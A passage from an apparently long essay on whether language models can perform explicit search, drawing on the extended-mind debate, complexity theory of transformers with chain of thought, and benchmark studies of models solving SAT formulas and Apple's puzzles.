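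The phrase "to the degree" matters because a solver leaves its user much more to do than an expert does. An expert takes the question as asked, fills in what the person forgot to mention, picks a method and objects if the question makes no sense. Kissat accepts only clauses and gives an answer about them, so the programmer with the scheduling problem has to do everything else. Someone who asks a chatbot to draw up the schedule is closer to Jones, and so is a language model that hands the whole problem to a stronger model. The complaint is right about these cases, but it doesn't apply to a programmer who uses a solver.

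### Marcus and Mirzadeh on human limits

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Gary Marcus grants that people have trouble with complex problems and heavy demands on memory. But cars have more stamina than people, and calculators don't make arithmetic errors, so he thinks we have every right to expect machines to do things we can't. Since existing programs solve the Tower of Hanoi perfectly, an AGI that can't do so reliably would be a step backwards.

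That is a reasonable demand to make of a product, but it doesn't help decide whether a system is intelligent. A calculator fully meets the demand for arithmetic but has no intelligence. The demand is also hard to reconcile with *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-wrote with Hendrycks and others four months later. That paper's standard is a well-educated adult, who can't solve large formulas by hand either. A model can meet the demand by calling a solver. Marcus welcomes models that solve the puzzles by writing code and sees this as a victory for combining neural networks with symbolic programs, though he says they don't yet do it reliably enough.

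Marcus also argues, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, that people often fail for lack of memory, but that this doesn't excuse language models, which have gigabytes of it. Most of those gigabytes hold the network's weights, which stay fixed while the model works, so the model has to take notes in its chain of thought. These notes can still hold far more than a person can keep in their head, and Marcus points out that the models failed on eight disks, where the 255 moves fit well within the limits on output length. So he is right that lack of memory doesn't excuse those failures.

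Memory matters less for hard SAT formulas. Plain DPLL needs to store only the formula and the current line of guesses, which for a hundred variables would fit on a few sheets of paper. A person with a notepad doesn't have time for millions of steps. A language model writes faster but also runs out of steps, so here the same limitation does explain why both fail.

Marcus also compares the puzzles to a math exam. A student might complain about having to integrate by hand when software gives the answer instantly, but the teacher already knows the answer and wants to know whether the student understands. This shows why a test without tools can be worthwhile. But the teacher could also describe a problem in words and let the student use the software, so the student must work out what to integrate. That would test understanding more directly, since students can learn to integrate by rote.

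Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author on the Apple study, gave an answer that doesn't rely on comparing models with people. In a message that Marcus quotes, he points to the models' failure to follow the steps that the team gave them, and concludes from their written thoughts that "their process is not logical and intelligent". He denies having argued that models aren't intelligent because they have limits and "humans don't have any limits".

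Mirzadeh's claim is about how the models fail, so pointing out that people also fail at ten disks doesn't answer it. In the same post, though, Marcus reports work by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati showing that the chains of thought models write don't always correspond to what they do. If so, a chain of thought is a poor guide to the underlying process, whether it is muddled or tidy. The models' failure to follow supplied steps is better evidence because it doesn't depend on interpreting their chains of thought.

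### Whether the tool is part of the mind

Some philosophers would give the user of a tool more credit. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that thinking can take place partly outside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, where falling shapes must fit into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing the rotate button takes about 300, and players often press it to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant rotated the shape, we would call that part of the player's thinking. Under what other philosophers call the parity principle, a process that would count as thinking inside the head also counts as thinking outside it.

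Clark and Chalmers extend this to beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga also wants to visit, remembers the address and walks there. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. Otto's case is clear because he consults the notebook constantly, can do so easily, trusts it automatically and accepted its contents when he wrote them down.

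If a solver on a laptop is part of the programmer's mind, then programmers can search exhaustively, and defenders of language models lose their counterexample, which depends on the premise that people can't. A model with a solver could then search exhaustively too. If the solver is not part of its user's mind, neither the programmer nor the model can search this way. Either position is consistent, but a defender can't consistently excuse a model from searching because people can't and also credit it with the solver's answers.

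In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa mock the extended mind with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of showing that an object is closely connected to a thinker and then wrongly concluding that it is part of the thinking. Nerves are closely connected to the muscles they control, but they aren't part of the muscles. Their proposed criterion is that a cognitive process must involve content that doesn't come from social convention. A solver would fail this test. In Kautz's puzzle, a variable meant that Alice owned house A only because GPT-4 had assigned it that meaning, and Kissat would have worked the same way if the variable had stood for a valve in a factory.

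In *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, Rowlands (2009) replies that supporters of the extended mind aren't confusing being connected to thinking with being part of it. They are arguing that some things we took for mere aids to thinking are part of it, and external tools are useful because they do what brains can't. But Rowlands agrees that they need a criterion for what counts as part of thinking, partly because of the worry, called cognitive bloat, that if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, the telephone directory or even the whole internet could be too.

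Ludwig (2014), in *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge*, illustrates this with Laura, who automatically checks facts on Wikipedia with her phone and trusts what she finds. Darwin's year of birth is in the first sentence of the article about him, so she can find it as quickly as Otto finds an address. By the same reasoning, she already knows the birth dates of hundreds of thousands of other people. One could exclude these by requiring people to have accepted the information in the past. But then if Otto replaced his notebook with a phone that found addresses faster, he would count as having forgotten where the museum is. Similarly, a programmer with Kissat installed would seem to know whether countless formulas are satisfiable without having seen any of them.

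Automatic trust causes a further problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people shouldn't automatically accept what a language model tells them, so a model used well is "consulted, not extended". The same goes for a solver whenever the encoding might contain a mistake. A programmer who never questioned the result would come closer to making the solver part of their mind, but would be a worse programmer. So the extended mind is a poor basis for judging how much credit someone deserves for delegating well.

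### Block's machine

Jones and the radio both pass on someone else's live responses. In Block's main example, nobody responds live. Two parties could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Imagine that a huge team lists every such conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. A machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin that way, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats this for each new sentence, always matching the whole conversation so far.

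The machine would converse as sensibly as a person whatever anyone typed, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Someone on the team thought of every clever joke it makes. If Block is right, two systems can behave identically although only one is intelligent, so intelligence depends partly on the inner process.

This supports Mirzadeh's interest in process, but not the claim that the process must be explicit search. Block imagines Martians who behave like us but process information very differently, and says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent for that reason. Millière and Rathkopf similarly argue that a network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if its method is unlike ours, while a network that has a giant table of memorized sums can't. Block's machine only searches a list of symbols under an exact rule, so explicit search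 and symbols aren't enough to make a system intelligent.

Block says that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as people do, however much they owe to their parents. So the example also doesn't imply that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its makers. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it matters whether it repeats that text or has learned methods that work on new problems.

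An obvious objection to the machine is that it would be too large to build. Block estimates that it would need some 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence. Size is still very useful for judging real systems. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, distinguishes memorizing from knowing. A system memorizes if its description has to grow with the number of answers it can give. It knows a domain if a description of fixed length covers an unlimited number of them.

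Even with only ten variables, SAT allows 960 possible clauses of three different variables. Each clause can be in a formula or not, which gives 2^960 formulas, or about 10^289. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so no lookup table could store an answer for each formula. A short program can decide any of these formulas by trying at most 1,024 assignments. If a system of ordinary size reliably solves new formulas drawn at random from this collection, it must be computing the answers somehow. Kissat would know SAT under Choi's definition, which applies to one domain at a time. The forwarding script would contribute nothing, because Kissat does all the computation that generalizes.

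Block considers whether a purely behavioral definition of intelligence could rule out the giant table by adding Newell and Simon's idea that intelligence has to avert an exponential explosion of search. If this means avoiding the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since their own methods may only postpone it. If postponing it long enough for practical purposes is sufficient, a trimmed version of the conversation machine might qualify. The same distinction applies to SAT solvers. Clause learning postpones the explosion for many formulas that engineers care about, but it still occurs on others. A definition that requires avoiding it altogether would therefore exclude solvers, even though people built them to search.

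### What is left after delegation

The best repair of the argument from human programmers is to excuse a system only from execution, meaning the work of carrying out a known procedure. It must still recognize what kind of problem it faces, encode it, choose or build a suitable tool, and check and interpret the result. A system that can't do these things can't be defended by pointing out that programmers use solvers too.

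How much intelligence someone shows in using a calculator depends on what they do with it. Someone who types in sums from a worksheet shows very little. But someone hiring eight-seat vans for 130 people has to realize that the problem calls for division, enter 130 ÷ 8, and see that the answer of 16.25 means 17 vans.

| | Recognizes the problem | Encodes it | Chooses or builds the tool | Checks and interprets the result |
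|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding script | No | No, it needs a finished formula | No, its author chose Kissat | No |
| Calculator user copying sums | No | No, the worksheet gives the sums | No, the calculator is provided | Perhaps notices a typing error |
| Calculator user hiring vans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by rounding up |
| Programmer with a scheduling problem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, against the original constraints |

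One could add a line to the script that substitutes Kissat's assignment into the formula and confirms that every clause holds. That would check the assignment but not the encoding, because the script has no access to the original problem.

Limiting the excuse to execution answers all three versions of the complaint. The script gets no credit, naming a tool doesn't excuse a system for misreading the question, and the person who emails an expert has handed over far more than execution. But the excuse should apply only to problems large enough that people also fail to carry out the steps, since working through the two-variable formula is execution too. Mirzadeh's result therefore still counts against the models of 2025 if people given the same steps would have followed them correctly for longer.

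A defender might try to delegate the remaining jobs too, by adding a program that turns problems into formulas. The same test applies to that program. If it handles only staff schedules, it is a narrow tool that someone else had to choose. A program that handles whatever people bring to it does most of the thinking, and the question becomes whether learned prediction was enough to produce it. Block's machine is a reason to test the program on unfamiliar problems, since it could have memorized the encodings of familiar ones.

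The remaining jobs also involve some search and logic. To notice that a formula omits a rule, a programmer has to think of an assignment that satisfies every clause but breaks the rule, which means trying possibilities and following their consequences. Critics can fairly say that the repaired argument still requires intelligent systems to search. Defenders can reply that this search covers only a handful of possibilities, not millions. The two sides still disagree about whether a network can learn to do this much search and logic reliably from prediction and further training, or whether engineers have to build it in.

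## What complexity theory says about searching by prediction

A network can search by prediction only if some setting of its weights can carry out the search, training finds such a setting, and the network gets through the steps without a fatal mistake. A network might be able to represent a procedure that it never learns, or learn one that it can't execute reliably. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need, mostly helps with the first condition.

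### One pass through the network

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token's position collect information from earlier positions, and a further calculation then updates each position separately. All positions do this at the same time, which makes it practical to train transformers on huge amounts of text. But designers fix the number of layers in advance, so a longer formula gives each layer more work to do in parallel without increasing the number of steps that can build on one another.

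Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a set number. An "and" gate, for example, requires all its inputs to be 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth (the length of the longest path from input to output) and a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input length n, like n² or n³ rather than 2^n. They proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass.

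Checking an assignment is in TC0. One layer of "or" gates can test every clause at once and a single "and" gate can combine the results, however many clauses there are. Finding a satisfying assignment seems to be harder, even in 2-SAT, where each clause has only two literals. The clause (a or b) implies that if either literal is false, the other must be true. If these implications are drawn as arrows, the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, one chain of arrows leads from true to false and another leads back.

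In the unsatisfiable four-clause formula on a and b, each chain has only two arrows. One leads from "a is true" to "b is true" to "a is false", and the other from "a is false" to "b is true" to "a is true". With more variables, the chains can become too long for a network with a fixed number of layers to follow one arrow at a time.

The formal result depends on a conjecture, because no one has ruled out a clever shortcut. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that transformers can't solve 2-SAT in one pass unless L = NL. L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, roughly enough to keep track of a few places in the input. NL is the same except that the computer may also make lucky guesses. Most theorists believe that L and NL differ. For SAT in general, Merrill and Sabharwal need only the much weaker assumption that TC0 is not equal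 to NP, where NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that the network's numbers have few digits compared with the length of the input. Their limit applies to exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs, so it doesn't rule out a large network solving small cases. A network can also save layers by joining chains in pairs, since two chains of ten arrows make one of twenty. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a limit that doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. A transformer can apply as many functions in a row as it has layers only if its width (how many numbers it keeps for each token) grows polynomially with the length of the text. A real model's width is fixed, so the model must fail at this task once the text is long enough.

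Skeptics are therefore right about a model that has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. If the usual conjectures in complexity theory hold, it can't solve 2-SAT in general, although ordinary programs can solve it quickly. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as easy to run in parallel would have similar limits. If so, training at a large scale would mean accepting those limits. But they exclude models that read their own output, which include every model that uses a chain of thought.

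### What writing things down adds

Each token that a model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass through all its layers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer that writes T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates. It writes the output of one gate at a time. For each gate, attention looks up the two earlier values that the gate needs, and the layer combines them. The circuit can be any depth, because the network can read a value it has written as easily as the original input. This also explains an earlier finding that having a model write a row of dots before its answer didn't help, since the dots store no results.

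Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine a series of reorderings of five items. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate for guessing among five options. Transformers that output each intermediate arrangement did well. Some transformers without a chain of thought had the intermediate arrangements as training targets and still did poorly, so the extra information alone does not explain the difference.

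What a transformer can compute depends on how many tokens it writes before answering. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that if the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer can solve only problems in L, which excludes 2-SAT if L ≠ NL. With a number of tokens proportional to the input's length, it can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once and has a fixed number of states. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, including 2-SAT.

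These results come from comparing the transformer with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A chain of t tokens can do whatever a Turing machine does in t steps, and a Turing machine can reproduce the chain in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input. So a chain of thought makes the transformer about as powerful as an ordinary computer running for a similar time. The proof that transformers can simulate a Turing machine assumes small changes to the standard design and an idealized form of attention, which divides its weight evenly among the positions it selects and ignores the rest. The upper limits on what transformers can do hold without these assumptions.

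### A transformer that writes out DPLL

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, designed a transformer that decides 3-SAT by writing out a DPLL search. It represents each clause as a list of zeros and ones, with an entry for every possible literal. Another list marks the literals that the current partial assignment has not made false. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the number of literals in the clause that could still be true. Attention is good at this kind of multiplication, so the transformer can examine every clause in one pass.

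If the count for a clause is zero, there is a conflict. If it is one, and that literal's variable has no value yet, the literal must be true. The network follows a fixed order of priority in choosing what to write. If every clause already holds, it declares the formula satisfiable. If there is a conflict, it backtracks, or declares the formula unsatisfiable when no guesses are left to undo. Otherwise it writes a literal that must be true, or guesses if there isn't one. For the formula (a or b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b), the counts would develop as follows:

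| Current assignment | (a or b) | (not a or b) | (not a or not b) | What the network does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 | 2 | guesses a |
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 | deduces b |
| a, b | 2 | 1 | 0 | backtracks to "not a" |
| not a | 1 | 2 | 2 | deduces b |
| not a, b | 1 | 2 | 1 | declares the formula satisfiable |

For formulas with up to p variables, the network needs seven layers and a number of weights that grows with p², and it writes at most p · 2^(p+1) tokens, which is about 42 million for 20 variables. Pan and colleagues built the network and ran it on 102,000 random formulas with 4 to 20 variables, close to the hard region, and it classified all of them correctly. Some came in pairs that differed in a single literal, one satisfiable and the other not, so the network could not have relied on superficial statistics.

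The chains were also much shorter than the maximum. None exceeded 8p · 2^(0.08p) tokens, or about 485 for 20 variables. Nobody has shown that this bound holds for larger formulas, but if it did, it would be about 205,000 tokens for 100 variables and 40 billion for 300.

Each version of the network works only up to a fixed number of variables and clauses. Real attention always gives a little weight to clauses it should ignore, and with enough clauses these errors add up and make the result wrong, so larger formulas need different parameters. But this looks like a defect of this construction. Merrill and Sabharwal's comparison with Turing machines covers any number of steps, so in their idealized model a single transformer could run DPLL on formulas of every size, given enough tokens and numerical precision.

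Veres's commenters asked what would stop a network from acquiring symbolic abilities. The transformer's architecture does not rule out DPLL on small formulas. But Pan and colleagues specified the procedure themselves and compiled it into the weights, which is much closer to building search in than to learning it.

### The worst cases

Transformers with polynomially long chains of thought can solve only problems in P. So if P ≠ NP, no transformer can correctly decide every 3-SAT formula using a chain of thought whose length is polynomial in the size of the formula.

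This applies to one network that handles formulas of every size. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each size, and such networks could contain facts computed in advance, perhaps in a training run that used a very large amount of computation. To rule this out as well, one has to assume that no family of polynomial-size circuits solves 3-SAT, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, though many theorists accept it.

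Pan and colleagues wrote that the hardness of SAT implies exponentially long chains of thought in the worst case. But P ≠ NP implies only that the chains grow faster than any polynomial, and there is less reason to expect exponential growth now that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A method that took 2^√n steps would be compatible with both the refutation and P ≠ NP, and it would need 1,024 steps for 100 variables and about 10^30 for 10,000. Theorists have proved, without assuming P ≠ NP, that DPLL takes exponentially many steps on some formulas, so a chain of thought that writes out DPLL must also be exponentially long on those formulas.

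It is unclear how close P ≠ NP is to a proof. In June 2026, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, suggested starting with something "galactically simpler", such as showing that SAT has no quadratic-time algorithm, and predicted that readers wouldn't succeed at that either. Five months later, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, which means that circuits made only of additions and multiplications need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute the permanent, one picks one entry from each row and each column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for every possible way of picking. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), this calculation is as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem. Chains of thought and SAT solvers can also compare numbers and examine single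 digits, so the proof doesn't limit them.

The solver Kissat runs on an ordinary computer, so P ≠ NP would limit it in the same way as a language model. It would limit people too if a computer could simulate the relevant brain activity with at most a polynomial slowdown, which seems likely, though nobody has proved it. If both conditions hold, no amount of intelligence makes the worst cases easy. This strengthens the argument from human programmers, but only for large formulas. P ≠ NP wouldn't explain why a model fails on a formula with 20 variables, since a few hundred tokens would be enough to solve it.

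Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, point out that the limits on transformers are also worst-case results, so little can be concluded from them about typical formulas. Even a proof that P = NP might not change much in practice because, as Basu and Sabin note, it wouldn't necessarily provide a method fast enough to be useful.

### What learning saves

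If search is possible but slow, the value of learning is how much search it avoids. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) develops this idea for tasks where answers can be checked automatically. A solver can eventually complete such a task without learning, by trying every candidate until one passes. One universal method runs every possible program, giving more time to shorter ones. It takes at most 2^L times as long as the best program for the task, where L is that program's length in bits.

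For a program of 100 bits, the factor is about 10^30, which makes the method useless. But someone who has solved related problems can describe the same program more briefly by reusing parts that worked before. If experience cuts the description to 20 bits, the factor drops to about a million. Achille and Soatto conclude that a system's learning should be measured by how much time it saves on new problems. A system with unlimited time could solve everything by brute force and would not need insight.

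This is close to Newell and Simon's idea of substituting recognition for search, and it makes prediction and search look less like strict alternatives. The better a learned predictor ranks the candidates, the less search is needed, and a perfect ranking would remove the need for search. If P ≠ NP, no fast predictor can rank the candidates perfectly for every 3-SAT formula, because it could be used to solve them all quickly. On some formulas, a fast predictor will therefore need search or fail.

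### How small errors add up

The theorems about chains of thought assume that every step is correct. Trained models make mistakes, and Achille and Soatto give the rule for how these accumulate: the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient example because n disks need 2^n − 1 moves. If a model makes each move correctly with the same probability, its chances of a perfect run are:

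| Disks | Moves | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99.99% accuracy per move | 99.999% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% | 99% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0% | 4% | 72% |

A model that is right 9,999 times out of 10,000 thus does very well with eight disks and very badly with fifteen, even though it follows the same procedure. A sudden drop in scores as puzzles grow doesn't show that the model lacks the procedure, and success with eight disks doesn't show that it would succeed with fifteen.

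The table assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every move, but they may come in clusters. Suppose a model averages one error per 10,000 moves, but makes them ten at a time when it loses its place. Then about 99% of ten-disk runs are perfect, instead of 90%. Accuracy may also fall as the text gets longer. If it is 99.99% for the first 255 moves and 99.9% after that, the chance of a perfect ten-disk run is about 45%.

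If a model checks each move and repairs nine out of ten mistakes without adding new ones, its accuracy per move rises from 99.99% to 99.999%, and its chance of solving fifteen disks rises from 4% to 72%. This works only if the check can catch the original mistakes. A model that applies the wrong rules will miss its own illegal moves when it checks them. Where a program can check the finished answer, the model can also start again after a failure, and at a 4% success rate it would need about 27 attempts on average.

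A bad guess only slows a SAT search, but a false deduction can rule out the only solution. Pan and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers to write DPLL searches, and checked both the verdicts and the individual steps. In one test on formulas with 6 to 10 variables, 99.99% of the verdicts were right, but only 88.72% of the searches followed the rules throughout. So in more than a tenth of cases, the model broke a rule somewhere and still reached the right verdict. Retrying helps less when a formula is unsatisfiable, because a "no" answer is much harder to check than a "yes".

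### From a possible network to a trained one

Pan and colleagues tested whether a transformer could learn the procedure by training each of these models on 500,000 formulas with complete DPLL searches written out. Even with six variables there are more than 10^56 possible formulas, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Their verdicts were nearly perfect on new formulas whose number of variables was within the training range, including formulas drawn in a different way from those in training. Their accuracy fell sharply on formulas with more variables than those in training.

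Pan and colleagues take this fall as support for their theory, in which the size of the network depends on the number of variables. The support is weak because the theory describes one way to build such a network and does not show that every network must have the same limit. The models may simply have learned a version of DPLL that depends on the size of the formulas. They also had correct searches to imitate, so their results don't show whether a model can discover backtracking from ordinary text or from rewards for right answers. Theorems about what transformers can represent don't establish this either.

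Next-token prediction can carry out explicit search given the right weights, as Pan and colleagues showed by building a network that does it. But a model almost certainly can't solve large formulas without writing anything down. It remains open whether training can produce the search or engineers have to build it in. Testing this takes experiments on trained models, with formulas small enough that a correct search would fit into the space the models have for writing.

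## Tests of language models working without tools

A random 3-SAT formula in the hard region with ten variables has about 43 clauses, and on average about three of its 1,024 assignments satisfy all of them. A person can search such a formula using DPLL on a few sheets of paper, so a language model with a long chain of thought has enough room to do the same. In 2025 Hazra and colleagues tested five models on a pool of about 5,000 random formulas of up to this size.

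The formulas came in two versions. One listed the clauses as numbers, with a minus sign for "not". The other was a menu puzzle in which each variable was a dish and each clause was a guest. Jay, for example, likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie, so Jay is happy if the table orders nachos, orders ratatouille or leaves out the pie. The model had to find an order that made every guest happy, or report that there wasn't one.

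Four of the models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, released between May 2024 and February 2025. They did well on menu puzzles in the easy regions, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region. Worked examples in the prompt didn't help. A program that always replied "impossible" would probably have beaten them there, because many formulas in the hard region are unsatisfiable. So the models must often have proposed orders that didn't satisfy everyone. They also did better on formulas with more solutions, as one would expect of a system that guesses.

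The fifth model, DeepSeek R1, is a reasoning model from January 2025. It was more accurate in the hard region than the other four were on easy formulas, and its accuracy hardly depended on how many solutions a formula had. It also solved nearly all the formulas in 2-SAT and Horn-SAT, another restricted form that ordinary programs solve quickly.

### What R1 wrote

Hazra and colleagues annotated some of the chains of thought. R1 checked whether either of DPLL's two rules applied. When neither did, it counted how often each variable occurred, picked a frequent one and followed the consequences. After a contradiction, it identified the guess responsible and went back to it. GPT-4o assigned variables one after another and never backtracked.

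R1 also made serious mistakes. On one satisfiable formula, it left part of the search unexplored and reported that the formula was unsatisfiable. Sometimes it overlooked a clause or kept using a value it had undone by backtracking. It often answered correctly that a hard formula had a solution but failed to find one, so a correct "yes" from R1 doesn't show that it completed a search.

Still, nobody wrote these rules into R1. DeepSeek made it by training V3 further, mainly with reinforcement learning, and V3 did far worse on the same puzzles. Pan and colleagues' models had complete searches to imitate, so their experiments left open whether training can produce explicit search without them. R1's training text almost certainly included descriptions of DPLL, so R1 didn't have to invent backtracking. But its results count against the claim that engineers must build in explicit search because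 training can't produce it. The results leave open whether training can make that search reliable.

### The same problem in another notation

In *SATQuest*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on formulas with 3 to 16 variables. They wrote each formula in mathematical symbols, in the number lists that solvers read, and as two kinds of story about friends who want cookies. The models had to decide whether formulas were satisfiable, find assignments that satisfied them, and do three harder tasks, such as satisfying as many clauses as possible. On average across all tasks and formats, OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025) scored 56%, R1 42%, and GPT-4.1 (April 2025), which is not a reasoning model, 38%.

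R1 did well with symbols and worse with the other notations. In a solver's notation, the line "−5 −1" means that variable 5 or variable 1 is false, but R1 sometimes took such a line to mean that both are false. Hazra and colleagues similarly noticed that R1's searches were less orderly on the menu puzzles than on formulas, and that it had trouble turning the menus into clauses.

Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, to find satisfying assignments for formulas with 3 to 8 variables. Training on problems written in mathematical symbols raised its success rate on such problems from 13% to 71%, but its success rate fell from 4% to under 1% when the same task was told as a story about cookies. Training on both versions gave 64% for symbols and 11% for stories.

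Rewarding a model for right answers can make it much better at solving formulas without teaching it to recognize the same problem in the cookie story. This is a difficulty for the argument from human programmers, which doesn't excuse a failure to encode a problem as a formula. A programmer who could solve the formula but not the story would need a colleague to encode the story.

### Answering "satisfiable" to nearly everything

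A verdict of "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" is easy to guess, so correct verdicts can be misleading. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen tested 12 models on more than 2,700 formulas. The formulas in their first experiment had 75 variables. At 3.5 clauses per variable, almost all random formulas are satisfiable, and most models scored close to 100%. At 5 or more clauses per variable, almost all are unsatisfiable, and most models scored close to zero. These models called nearly every formula satisfiable at both ratios. The main exceptions were GPT-5 (August 2025) and o1 (2024), and o1 leaned toward "unsatisfiable" more than the others did.

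To remove the advantage of guessing, Zhang, Chen and Chen built pairs of nearly identical formulas with opposite answers. For each pair, they took an unsatisfiable formula and made it satisfiable with a small edit, such as adding or removing a "not", replacing one variable with another or deleting a clause. The Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR) is the share of pairs in which a model classifies both formulas correctly.

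| Way of answering | Accuracy | ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 50% | 0 |
| A coin flip for each formula | 50% | 0.25 |
| Right on every satisfiable formula and 60% of unsatisfiable ones | 80% | 0.60 |

The models that don't reason at length before answering typically scored below 0.2 on formulas with 25 or more variables. They scored worse than coin flips would because they heavily favored one answer.

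The prompt may have made these models look worse than they are. It required a step-by-step method but limited the output to the verdict, some search statistics and the values of the variables, "with no extra explanation". A reasoning model can still search in its chain of thought before answering, but an ordinary model that follows the instruction has nowhere to write out a search, and theory gives little reason to expect a good answer from a single pass.

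GPT-5 had an ADR of 0.79 at 25 variables. In an extra run at 50 variables, its ADR was 0.35, but only about 20% of the attempts finished in time. If timeouts had counted as errors, the ADR could have been at most about 0.2, so the 0.35 must cover only the attempts that finished, which may have been on the easier formulas.

The timeouts are not surprising. If the bound from Pan and colleagues' experiments held for larger formulas, a transformer that wrote only literals would need up to 800 tokens for 25 variables and 6,400 for 50. Reasoning models write more than that. Hazra and colleagues point out that R1's chains of thought contain a lot of inner dialogue that doesn't advance the search. At 20 tokens per step, the same two searches would take up to 16,000 and 128,000 tokens. GPT-5 may therefore have failed at 50 variables because it searched too slowly, not because it was unable to search.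 It remained accurate at 50 variables on 2-SAT, which doesn't require a long search.

Zhang, Chen and Chen also translated the formulas into problems about graphs, in which the model had to decide whether a limited number of points could touch every connection. At 25 variables, GPT-5's ADR dropped from 0.79 on the formulas to about 0.27 on the graphs. This looks like R1's trouble with menus, but the graphs are also much bigger than the formulas, since the standard translation turns 25 variables and 100 clauses into 350 points. Across all models, the verdicts on formula and graph agreed 75% of the time, but a model that always answered "yes" would reach 100%.

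### Apple's puzzles

Apple's study is better known than any of these, though none of its puzzles is a SAT formula. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles that they could make larger step by step:

- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to change places by sliding into the empty space or jumping over one checker of the other color. They can't move backward.
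- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and some experiments also used o3-mini. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong.

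On the smallest puzzles, models without a chain of thought matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed on large ones. With its chain of thought, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks but almost never with eight. R1 solved eight disks in 18% of attempts and never solved nine. In River Crossing, models mostly failed even with three actors and three agents, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings.

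Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed "generalizable reasoning" beyond a certain complexity. Critics answered that other flaws in the experiment could explain the failures.

### Which objections hold

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote most of it. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him calling it "obvious satire". Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, cites its intent as a joke and its mathematical errors as reasons to disregard it. But some of its points are easy to check, and they could be correct even if the reply was a joke.

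One objection is that long solutions exceed the models' token limit. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, twelve need 41,000 and thirteen need 82,000, which is over the limit. The objection is correct for thirteen disks or more, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from their revised version. But it can't explain failures at eight disks, where the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, long before the models could have reached the limit.

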